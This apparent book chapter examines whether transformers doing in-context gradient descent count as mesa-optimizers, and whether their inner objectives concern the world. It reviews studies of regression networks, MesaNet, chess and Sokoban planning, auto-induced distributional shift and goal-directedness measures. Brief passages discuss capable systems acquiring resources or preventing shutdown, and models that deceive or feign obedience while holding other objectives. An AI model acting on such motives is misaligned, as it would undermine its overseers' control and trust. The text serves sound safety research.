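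Gradient descent would produce this pattern, in which surprising outcomes change a model's predictions more than expected ones. With the usual loss for predicting words, the push towards the observed outcome is proportional to one minus its predicted probability, so it is nine times as strong for an outcome predicted at 10% as for one predicted at 90%. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) describes a study that concluded from this pattern that in-context learning involves an implicit error-driven mechanism like gradient descent. But surprising evidence also changes a Bayesian's beliefs more, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which account is right.

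In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) therefore looked inside Llama-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights, and two smaller Llama 3 models, which gave similar results. They gave each model sentences with the same verb and structure, and averaged its activations at the verb of the next sentence. This average is a steering vector, another name for the task vectors described earlier. They then added the vector to the activations for a new sentence with no examples before it. In Llama-2-13B, from layer 15 of 40 onwards, this made the model favour the structure of the original examples.

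They then tested whether the vectors carried the verb's usual preference for one structure. Using 2,200 vectors, they found a direction that predicted this preference, and edited the vectors along it. The edits showed that the model uses this information. Reversing the preference reversed its relationship with the strength of priming, and giving all verbs the same preference removed the differences between them.

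The result for errors was different. The vectors also contained information about how far each example departed from the verb's usual preference, and editing that information changed the model's behaviour roughly as a gradient update would. But the unedited vectors didn't reproduce the stronger effect of surprising examples. Verbs that usually take the "to" structure pushed the model further towards it, whereas an error-driven update would push less when the structure was expected. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the vectors contained the error information but that the model didn't use it to produce its output.

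This is evidence against the gradient-descent account, though not strong evidence. A steering vector captures only part of what happens when a model processes examples, and the full model does respond more to surprising ones. The error could affect the output through a mechanism the vector omits, such as attention to the examples.

Llama-2-13B is the largest pretrained model in any of these tests. It came out in 2023 and has less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-3, so even the results from May 2026 are about a fairly old and small model.

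## Does a forward pass that performs gradient descent count as an optimizer?

The answer depends on how strictly one reads the 2019 definition. A network that takes several gradient steps is arguably searching for a good in-context model. But the loss it reduces isn't stored anywhere in the network, so nobody could read it off or replace it. Researchers who accept the same experimental results disagree about how much this matters.

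### The definition, clause by clause

The two-layer network from the worked example is a good test case for the definition's three clauses, which cover candidates, search and an explicit objective. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the network moves $W$ from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5.

The space of candidates is the set of all possible slopes. But this clause is easy to satisfy. An image classifier also has a space of candidates, its possible labels, and Hubinger and colleagues didn't count ordinary classifiers as optimizers.

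It is less clear that the network searches. A single layer goes straight from a fixed starting point to one new slope without comparing it with anything. The two-layer network has a better claim to be searching, because its second step depends on the errors that remain after the first, but it never checks whether the loss has fallen. If the numbers in the prompt are ten times larger, the first layer overshoots to 100 and the second takes $W$ to −4,800. Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed learning rate doesn't check its progress either, and it would diverge in the same way. A definition of search that excludes the network for this reason would therefore also exclude the simplest kind of base optimizer.

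The clause about the objective is the hardest to meet, and on its ordinary meaning the network fails it. After the first layer, the target slots of the two examples hold 1 and 2, the amounts by which the slope 1 falls short. The activations therefore contain the errors but not the loss, which is 1.25 at that point. Squared error enters only through how the layer uses the errors, which is to multiply each one by its input and add up the results. A programmer could write this update in one line, and that program wouldn't contain a loss function either. A mathematician could derive squared error from the update, but if that were enough, the word "explicitly" would add nothing to the definition.

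### The dispute over the 2022 paper

Readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, argued about this soon after the first regression experiments. A post titled *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* summarizes the 2022 work by von Oswald and colleagues and quotes two opposing reactions. A commenter called davidad described the results as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, replied that calling such a network an optimizer was "vacuous", arguing that any program can be described as optimizing something if one picks a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does. To avoid this problem, the definition of an optimizer should require it to be retargetable, meaning able to adapt to a change of objective.

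The two example pairs show what the trained layer can't do. Suppose the objective were the mean absolute error, which counts an error of 4 as twice as bad as an error of 2, instead of four times as bad. Starting from $W=0$ with a learning rate of 0.2, one gradient step on each loss gives

$$\Delta W_{\text{squared}}=\frac{0.2}{2}\,(2\times 1+4\times 2)=1,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{absolute}}=\frac{0.2}{2}\,(1\times 1+1\times 2)=0.3$$

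The step for absolute error uses only the sign of each error, so the 2 and the 4 both become 1. The trained layer can only make the move of 1. It has no operation that turns 2 and 4 into 1 and 1, and new weights wouldn't add one, because linear attention can only multiply and add. A user could get a move of 0.3 by entering the pairs as (1, 1) and (2, 1), but then the user would be computing the signs for the layer.

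Nostalgebraist describes the transformers as implementing "gradient descent on squared error" as a single fixed procedure, rather than implementing gradient descent in general and applying it to squared error. A general program accepts a loss function and computes the gradient itself, so switching to absolute error means changing one line. Nostalgebraist had no objection to saying that the networks perform gradient descent, as long as people meant the fixed procedure.

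The charge of vacuity goes too far. Squared error is a standard loss, and von Oswald and colleagues used it to predict how the trained layer would behave on unusually large inputs and when applied repeatedly. A function chosen after the fact would fit any program and predict nothing. The layer is also flexible in what it fits, which the prompt determines, although its measure of a bad fit is fixed in the weights.

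On the wider issue, nostalgebraist has the better case. A general planner could stay competent while pursuing the wrong objective, but it is hard to see how a layer that can only perform one fixed update could do so. One participant in the discussion replied that the paper still fit the 2019 definition, and that reserving "optimizer" for power-seeking systems would exclude the gradient descent that trains neural networks. That is a fair point about the word, but under such a broad definition, finding an optimizer is less alarming than it sounds.

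### How much of the circuit may change

The post's author came to agree that retargetability was a sensible requirement, but asked where to draw the line. A network might be able to perform gradient descent on three different losses, with the prompt selecting one. In another network, no prompt could change the loss, but changing an internal parameter would. The author also asked how much of a circuit could change before it became a new circuit rather than the old one with a new objective, and suggested that there might be no clear cutoff, as with the word "agent".

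In the worked example, a feed-forward network placed before the attention layer could replace each target with its sign. The attention layer would then move $W$ by 0.3 with its own matrices unchanged. Further steps would need more new parts, because the network would have to track the size of each error to detect when its sign changes. Whether this counts as retargeting the old circuit or building a new one is partly subjective, but systems still differ in how much of their machinery stays the same when the objective changes. A general gradient-descent program keeps everything except the line that defines the loss. A network with three built-in losses can switch easily, but only among those three.

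### Layers that optimize by design

Researchers have also built layers with an objective from the start. One is the mesa-layer from the 2023 paper by von Oswald and colleagues, which applies to each query the matrix

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_{\Phi}\;\frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\lVert v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$$

The keys $k$ are the inputs, the values $v$ are the targets, and the last term penalizes large weights. If the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and $\lambda=1$, the solution is 10/6, the ridge regression slope from earlier.

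This layer minimizes a loss, but it doesn't search. It stores 1 / (penalty + sum of squared keys) and updates this number exactly after each token. In the example, the number goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/6, and multiplying 1/6 by 10 gives the slope. The layer was also slow to train because it had to process tokens one at a time.

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replaced the exact correction with an iterative method. Their layer stores two running sums, $G$ for values times keys and $H$ for keys times keys, and learned gates let older tokens fade. Without fading, $G$ is 10 and $H$ is 5 in the example. Leaving out the penalty, the loss is then

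$$\tfrac12H\Phi^2-G\Phi+\text{constant}=2.5\,\Phi^2-10\,\Phi+10$$

A MesaNet layer's memory holds the coefficients that define its objective, so it represents that objective about as explicitly as it could. To divide the query by $H$ plus the penalty, the layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate answer step by step and can stop once the remaining error is small enough. Because it has candidate answers, a test of progress and an explicit objective, MesaNet meets the 2019 definition more clearly than the trained regression networks do.

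It would still fail nostalgebraist's test, because $G$ and $H$ alone don't determine the absolute error and the solver handles only quadratic losses. So a system can represent its objective explicitly and still be unable to optimize a different one.

MesaNet is also an awkward example of a *mesa*-optimizer, because engineers wrote its solver. Training determines the keys, values, queries, gates and penalty, and therefore which regression problems the layers solve. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise say that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers.

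MesaNet works reasonably well for language. It was tested against a transformer and several recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. The models had up to 1 billion weights, shared the same surrounding architecture and were trained on the same data, with 50 billion tokens for the largest. On six sets of text, MesaNet's average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.79. This was about the same as the transformer's and slightly better than the 13.87 of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that takes one gradient step per token instead of solving the whole problem.

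| Test, models with 1 billion weights | MesaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that depends on longer context | 45.0% | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Recalling information from the prompt | 41.8% | 39.5% | 52.3% |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 10.1% | 8.9% | 7.0% |

MesaNet predicted better than the transformer early in a sequence and worse later. It also needed more computation at inference than other recurrent networks. It used 30 solver steps by default, but stopping at a fixed error tolerance cut the average to about 9 with no loss of performance.

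The 2023 paper argued that if transformers already fit models to their input, a layer that does this fitting exactly should improve them. MesaNet gives this idea only modest support. Solving the regression fully worked slightly better than taking single gradient steps. But MesaNet did not beat the transformer overall, and its much lower recall score suggests that softmax attention does something useful that least squares can't replace.

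### Search and control

The 2019 definition also leaves out some systems that people might want to call optimizers. In *Selection vs Control*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of process. Selection generates and evaluates candidates before settling on one, as a planning program does, while control steers the one situation it is in, as a thermostat does. A controller doesn't have to represent its objective, so an observer may have to infer it. Demski notes that the 2019 definition covers only selection, and he prefers to count both as optimization.

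He later applied the distinction to trained networks. Mesa-search is a learned process that searches through options internally, while mesa-control steers towards a result with simpler learned rules. He thought mesa-controllers might be less of a concern because they don't plan strategically with a model of the world. They could still be a problem, since a learned controller might steer skilfully towards the wrong result, and a test that looked only for internal search would miss it.

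In-context gradient descent partly resembles both selection and a thermostat. As in selection, the slopes 1 and 1.5 exist only within the calculation, and the network can revise them before it outputs a prediction. However, each revision is a fixed response to the current error, like a heater that runs harder the colder the room is. The network differs from a thermostat because a heater changes the temperature it will measure next, while the network's prediction has no effect on the pairs in its prompt.

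### Looking ahead in games

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from games, where planning requires a network to represent future moves. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network by itself. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass. It learned from the results of an earlier engine's searches, which some kind of look-ahead would help it reproduce.

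The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the starting player's second. In one experiment, they replaced the activations on a single square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in layer 10 to the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. Replacing the activations on most other squares had a much smaller effect.

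They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing one number from this head's attention pattern had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and left open whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) has since reported evidence that Leela processes alternative lines and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

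The chess network Leela can find a good move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela favoured after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the solution but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted towards safer moves. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. When the researchers steered the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This is a problem for defining an optimizer as a system that chooses whatever scores best, because Leela can look ahead and evaluate positions, yet tendencies learned in training sometimes decide its move.

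The closest match to learned search comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a recurrent network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner. The network's activations record, for each square, the direction in which the network will push a box. Its weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path turns out badly, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so an alternative can form. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that a Sokoban agent applies a learned search to an implicit model of its environment.

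Unlike the regression networks, the Sokoban networks build candidate plans and discard some of them. It is less clear whether the Sokoban networks represent an objective explicitly. The targets are part of the input, so the networks make new plans for a new level, but the rule that boxes belong on targets may be spread across the weights that extend the plans.

### Planning words

Language models can also represent a word well before they produce it. Anthropic researchers found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Its activations represented "rabbit" in advance, and when the researchers changed this representation, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed. This is retargetability on a small scale, because the same process could write a line leading to a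 different ending when only the representation of the ending was changed.

Smaller models show much less of this. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call something planning only if the representation causes the model to produce the planned word and also shapes the preceding words to prepare for it. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly, the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next.

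Only the 14-billion-weight model reliably used "an" where it was needed. Switching off its features for the planned word made it do so less often. Amplifying the 4- and 8-billion-weight models' own features for the planned word corrected many of their mistakes, so those models seem to have an early form of the same mechanism.

Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy in ordinary rhyming. The models had chosen a sound in advance, but although the words before the rhyme also changed, they didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models learn separate planning mechanisms for separate tasks rather than one general planner.

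*What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning even in the smallest models it examined, and the circuits involved differ between tasks. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes predicted the coming rhyme better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. This advantage grew from 0.11 in a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights to 0.38 in one with 27 billion. Like other probe results, this doesn't show that the models use the information.

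None of these results shows a language model scoring several candidate words against an explicit objective, so they don't establish search in the 2019 sense. They do show a representation of a future output that influences the steps towards it, which in-context regression lacks. The open models tested are small by current standards, and each of these studies found that planning increases with size. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan, because the training text supplies the correct next word even after a bad prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own output, so poor planning affects later output and the pressure to plan may be greater.

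## Is the inner objective a goal about the world?

In the regression experiments, the inner objective is not a goal about the world. Even if a network that takes gradient steps counts as an optimizer, its objective is only to fit a temporary model to numbers already in the prompt, and its output can't change those numbers. A large language model might also have objectives that do concern the world, but the regression results provide very little evidence about whether it does.

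### Four questions

To find out what an objective is about, we can ask what the system varies, what the objective scores, whether the system's output can change what is scored, and whether the objective outlasts the current input.

The two-layer network from the worked example adjusts a slope, and its objective measures how well that slope fits the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). The network outputs a prediction for the query 3, and that prediction cannot change the pairs.

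The layers change only working copies of the targets, which are held in the activations. The first layer lowers these copies from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, reducing each only by the amount that the new slope accounts for. If rewriting the data counted as success, the quickest solution would be to set every target to zero, and the construction doesn't do that.

The fitting rule stays in the weights, but the objective of fitting these two pairs lasts only as long as the prompt. Nothing in the network still biases it toward a slope of 2 on the next prompt.

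| System | What it varies | What its objective scores | Can its output change that? | Does the objective last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression network | A temporary slope | Fit to the pairs in the prompt | No | The fitting rule does, but the data change with each prompt |
| Thermostat | Whether the heater is on | How far the room is from the set temperature | Yes | Until someone changes the setting |
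| Training algorithm, with fixed text | The network's weights | Predictions of that text | No | For the whole training run |
| Animal seeking food | Its movements and habits | Whether it gets food | Yes | Hunger returns after each meal |

We can infer little about what a system's objective refers to from how well it optimizes. The thermostat is the simplest of these systems, yet its objective concerns the world more directly than the regression network's does. The training algorithm is by far the most powerful optimizer in the table, but when it works on fixed text, its objective is no more about outcomes than the regression network's.

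The animal is the clearest case of a goal, although approaching food is weaker evidence of one than it seems. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, who argued that only strict laboratory tests can show whether an animal's behaviour is intentional. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives one reason to treat the animal differently from a thermostat. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and probably no single physiological mechanism covers all of these cases and no others. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. By contrast, one mechanism explains everything a simple thermostat does, and one formula explains everything the regression network does.

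The question about outputs is harder to answer when a model generates text, because the software adds each output to the input. Suppose a network that predicts the next observation is given 1, 2, 4 and has computed a slope of 1.5. It predicts 6. If the software appends the 6, the sequence now contains the pair (4, 6), which a slope of 1.5 fits perfectly, so the output has lowered the average error. But the network calculated 6 from the earlier pairs, without estimating how the output would affect later ones. An objective is about consequences only if the system chooses between outputs because of their consequences, which this network didn't do.

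### Why the objective matters more than the label

In the Alignment Forum discussion of the 2022 paper by von Oswald and colleagues, one participant argued that most of the concern about optimizers depends on what they optimize. The concern is that a capable system might acquire resources or prevent people from switching it off, because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. This reasoning requires an objective that depends on the real-world consequences of the system's outputs. The participant gave $(x^2-2)^2$ as an example of an objective that doesn't. Minimizing it gives a square root of 2, where the function equals zero, and more money or computers wouldn't lower it any further.

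The reply mentioned earlier was that a system can be an optimizer without seeking power. Both claims can be true, because the reply is about which systems count as optimizers, while the original argument is about which of those systems are dangerous. The first participant did not dispute the 2019 definition, but thought it missed most of what makes optimizers dangerous.

According to another comment, the regression results bear on the safety debate because they are evidence that training can favour a network with an optimization algorithm inside it, which some people had doubted. The results do not settle the separate argument that training favours inner objectives about accuracy over ones about outcomes.

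### When a predictor can influence its data

Prediction error and consequences are easy to separate when the data are fixed, but can be hard to separate when predictions affect what happens next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that the clicks are easier to predict.

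They built a very small test of whether a learner takes the second route. At every step, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will have no randomness at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. If that variance is greater than 0.25, a learner that took the future into account would make the less accurate prediction.

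Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many of these learners failed the test, even though the loss function was the same. The outer loop scored each learner at the end of an interval, after its earlier predictions had changed the data. In a simulated recommendation system, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

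This is relevant to in-context learning because pretraining is also an outer loop around an inner learner. But when the pretraining text is fixed, predictions can't make later text easier to predict, so the outer loop can't reward that effect. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a forum post, similarly argues that a learner that is only compared with existing data has no incentive to form the idea that its calculations affect anything beyond the calculations themselves.

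The safeguard depends on how people use the predictions. The forum comment *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* says that training rewards self-fulfilling prophecies if people read a prediction and act on it before training the model on whether it came true, but not if nobody looks at the prediction until the outcome is known. The comment adds that a superintelligent model might work out that self-fulfilling prophecies exist even if training had never rewarded one. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* analyses an expert who predicts the result of each option open to a decision-maker. An expert who cares only about accuracy has an incentive to steer the decision-maker towards the most predictable option. Hudson removes this incentive by having several experts compete in a zero-sum game.

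Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, bases a definition of agency on this difference. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because their training is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and that systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from correct answers, are not. By this definition, the regression networks are not agents. The test by Krueger and colleagues complicates the division because their predictor was trained on squared error against given targets, yet it learned to exploit its effects on later inputs once the outer loop rewarded them. The division should therefore depend on whether anything in the training process selects for those effects.

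### Predicting behaviour from a goal

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more permissive test. He argued that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in abundance by treating it as a rational agent. To do this, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, then predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance.

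Dennett's view doesn't make everything an agent, because the intentional stance has to provide predictions that we couldn't easily get otherwise. He illustrated this with the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilized world and believes it is there now, and correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew it wouldn't move, and invented the desire to fit.

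The intentional stance predicts the two-layer regression network less well than a description of its design does. A rational agent that wanted the smallest error on (1, 2) and (2, 4) would choose a slope of 2 and answer 6 to a query of 3. The network outputs 4.5, exactly what two gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.2 would give. The design description also predicts the network's enormous overshoot when all the numbers are ten times larger, which an agent that wanted a small error would avoid. Deeper networks come much closer to the best fit, so the intentional stance would predict them better, but so would the formula for least squares.

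Dennett also explained why a thermostat is a poor example of a believer. With different connections, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states are hardly about heat. If it had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would be much harder to use for anything else, and its states would come to be about the room it heats and that room's temperature. The regression network is even less connected to a particular subject, because its calculation would be the same whether the pairs were prices, lengths or temperatures.

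### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They compare how well two hypotheses predict a system's actions. One is that it acts at random, and the other is that it pursues a certain goal with some degree of competence. For a single decision, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log\frac1n\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}$$

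$D$ is the action, $S$ is what the system observes, $n$ is the number of possible actions, and $\pi$ describes how the system actually behaves. The utility $U$ assigns a value to each outcome. The model agent $\pi_\beta$ gives higher probability to actions with higher expected utility, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it favors them.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Suppose getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best choice of $\beta$ is the natural logarithm of 2, which makes the model agent choose the cheese 80% of the time as well. Its predictions have an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the score reflects only how unlikely the behaviour is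 to be unrelated to the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for any utility it can't affect. The regression network therefore scores zero if we treat its output as the action and the fit to the prompt's pairs as the utility. It also scores zero for any utility that depends only on what the numbers might represent, such as house prices.

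Other choices of utility or action give the regression network a positive score. If the utility is the network's distance from the right answer, which its output affects, then any accurate predictor counts as goal-directed, however it works. We could also treat the temporary slope as the action, and the network would then score well for reducing the error on the pairs. This matches the sense in which it optimizes, but the outcome is still a quantity inside the calculation.

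MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on such choices. With a flexible enough set of utilities, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own outputs, so applying the measure to a language model's text would reveal little. They tested the measure only in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The score fell when the agent acted more randomly, but also when they enlarged the goal area, because more ways of acting then succeeded by accident. They also warn that a low score may only mean that researchers didn't measure the variable the system was pursuing.

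### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A system's past behaviour may fit a goal by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow effectively, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

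Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse on ice, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A thermostat fails this test for agency, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning: the training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't, because its weights no longer change.

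The regression network adapts to its data, so changing the second target from 4 to 6 changes the slope. But it has no information about the effects of its predictions, so it would give the same answer whether people ignored the prediction or used it to set a price. By this definition, the trained network is not an agent. A frozen network that received a record of its own actions and their results could be one, because it might adapt to them within the context.

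### Is there a fact of the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard reject attempts to measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern the difference between having a goal and being able to reach it. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese can't be told apart from one wandering around. Other objections concern how precisely behaviour identifies a goal. A mouse that eats cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in the maze fits all three. They also argue that measuring goals becomes computationally intractable when several agents respond to one another.

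They don't think looking inside the system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so the goal is not directly encoded in them.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that goals are hard to read from raw weights. Von Oswald and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing predictions and sensitivities, which don't depend on how a network arranges its weights.

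The objection about precision does apply to the regression networks, because minimizing a penalized error and averaging over possible slopes can give the same answer. We might never be able to say which is the network's "real" objective. But both descriptions refer only to the numbers in the prompt, so this uncertainty is no reason to think the objective concerns the world.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that anyone who follows Dennett must give up objective measurement, because a goal is then only part of a useful explanation. Dennett explicitly resisted this reading. He held that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds in predicting a system is "perfectly objective". Several descriptions may work equally well for one system, but that doesn't mean every description works for every system.

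### What else the network may contain

A harmless objective in one part of a network doesn't rule out other objectives elsewhere in it. A language model could fit a small regression model in a few of its layers and still choose its words by a process that takes their consequences into account. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* acknowledges this limit in its own argument, saying that even a proof that the predictive part of an advanced AI is safe would be "an infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole system is.

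Arguments from the training loss are also weaker for learned optimizers. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, another forum post, assumes that people know the learning algorithm and keep it fixed. If a search finds the algorithm instead, the post calls the situation "even worse", because the result might only pose as a predictor. Mesa-optimization fits this second case, since training finds the inner algorithm. Researchers could examine what training had found in the regression experiments, but they can't yet do this for most of a large language model.

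*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that a model trained only to predict text can imitate agents, but that these agents are systematically wrong about the consequences of their own actions. Further training on the model's own outputs, which is common in post-training, often corrects this error, so we can't assume that an assistant's objectives are as narrow as a pure predictor's.

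The strength of this argument depends on how much of a network remains unexplained. In the single linear layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained, one gradient step explains the weights almost completely, which leaves hardly any room for a second objective. In a model with billions of weights, the explained part is tiny.

None of this is evidence that the other objectives exist, and behaviour alone may not show whether they do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objective may still be helpful and obedient because that serves its purposes. Bad behaviour is ambiguous too, because if a model deceives someone after its prompt has given it a reason to, the objective in the prompt can explain the deception, whether or not the model has one of its own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive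 Mechanisms* (September 2026) reports that no known experiment resolves this ambiguity and independently establishes agency from deceptive behaviour.

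## Can learning in context pursue rewards and outcomes?

Learning in context can pursue rewards and outcomes, at least in small simulated environments. Some networks earn more reward from one attempt to the next using only the record of earlier attempts in their input, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. The regression networks fitted numbers because that was the best way to predict their training prompts, but other training data can produce an inner objective that depends on the results of the network's actions.

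### Learning from rewards in a network's activations

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's weights so that its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, makes rewarded actions more likely. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train one agent on many related tasks and include its recent actions and rewards in its input. The agent can then use its memory of those actions and rewards to work out what the current task requires.

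In 2016, Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues at DeepMind separately introduced deep-learning versions of this method, which Duan's group called RL². In 2018, Wang, the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick and others applied the idea to the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They proposed that dopamine-driven learning slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then carries out a second, faster learning procedure.

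Their simplest tasks were bandits, named after slot machines. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better lever changes from task to task. A left payout or a right failure multiplies the odds that the left lever is better by four, and a left failure or a right payout divides them by four. The best policy only needs to keep a running total, adding 1 in the first case and subtracting 1 in the second, and pull the left lever whenever the total is positive. A network that keeps this total in its activations learns which lever is better while its weights stay the same.

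Wang and colleagues also tested whether their trained network used a model of its environment. In their task, each first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and the agent may then get a reward. If an unusual transition leads to a reward, an agent that only repeats rewarded actions will make the same first choice again. An agent that uses a model of the task will switch, because the other choice leads to the rewarding place more often, and the network behaved as this agent would.

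### A learning algorithm, or conditioning on observations?

According to Botvinick, a learning algorithm inevitably emerges when reinforcement learning trains a system with memory on a series of related tasks. In 2020, participants in an online AI safety discussion disagreed about whether this was evidence that training tends to produce mesa-optimizers.

One critic argued that this result was to be expected, because the best policy for a bandit task has to track past rewards and reinforcement learning often finds nearly optimal policies for simple tasks. The critic accepted that the network learns in its activations, and thought it reasonable to call the process either a separate learning algorithm or conditioning on observations, but objected to treating an expected result as new evidence.

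A defender of the account pointed out that the researchers knew machine learning well and still presented the finding as novel. The defender also doubted that Duan and colleagues' maze-solving agent could find exits so quickly without something like search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had called the two groups' work the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers, but Hubinger agreed that the 2018 result was not new evidence for them.

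The lever example supports the critic. The running total is a learning procedure, but it doesn't compare candidate policies or evaluate them against an objective, so a network that learns from reward isn't necessarily searching. If "search" is broad enough to include the running total, any agent that adapts quickly is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and we learn very little from finding one. The result is still relevant to goals, because the running total guides actions that affect the agent's next reward, whereas the regression network's prediction could not change the pairs it was fitting.

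### Algorithm Distillation

In meta-reinforcement learning, the outer training process rewards the agent, so the agent naturally learns to seek reward. Laskin, Wang and colleagues got a similar result from training on prediction alone in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022).

They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on thousands of separate tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer on these learning histories to minimize

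$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

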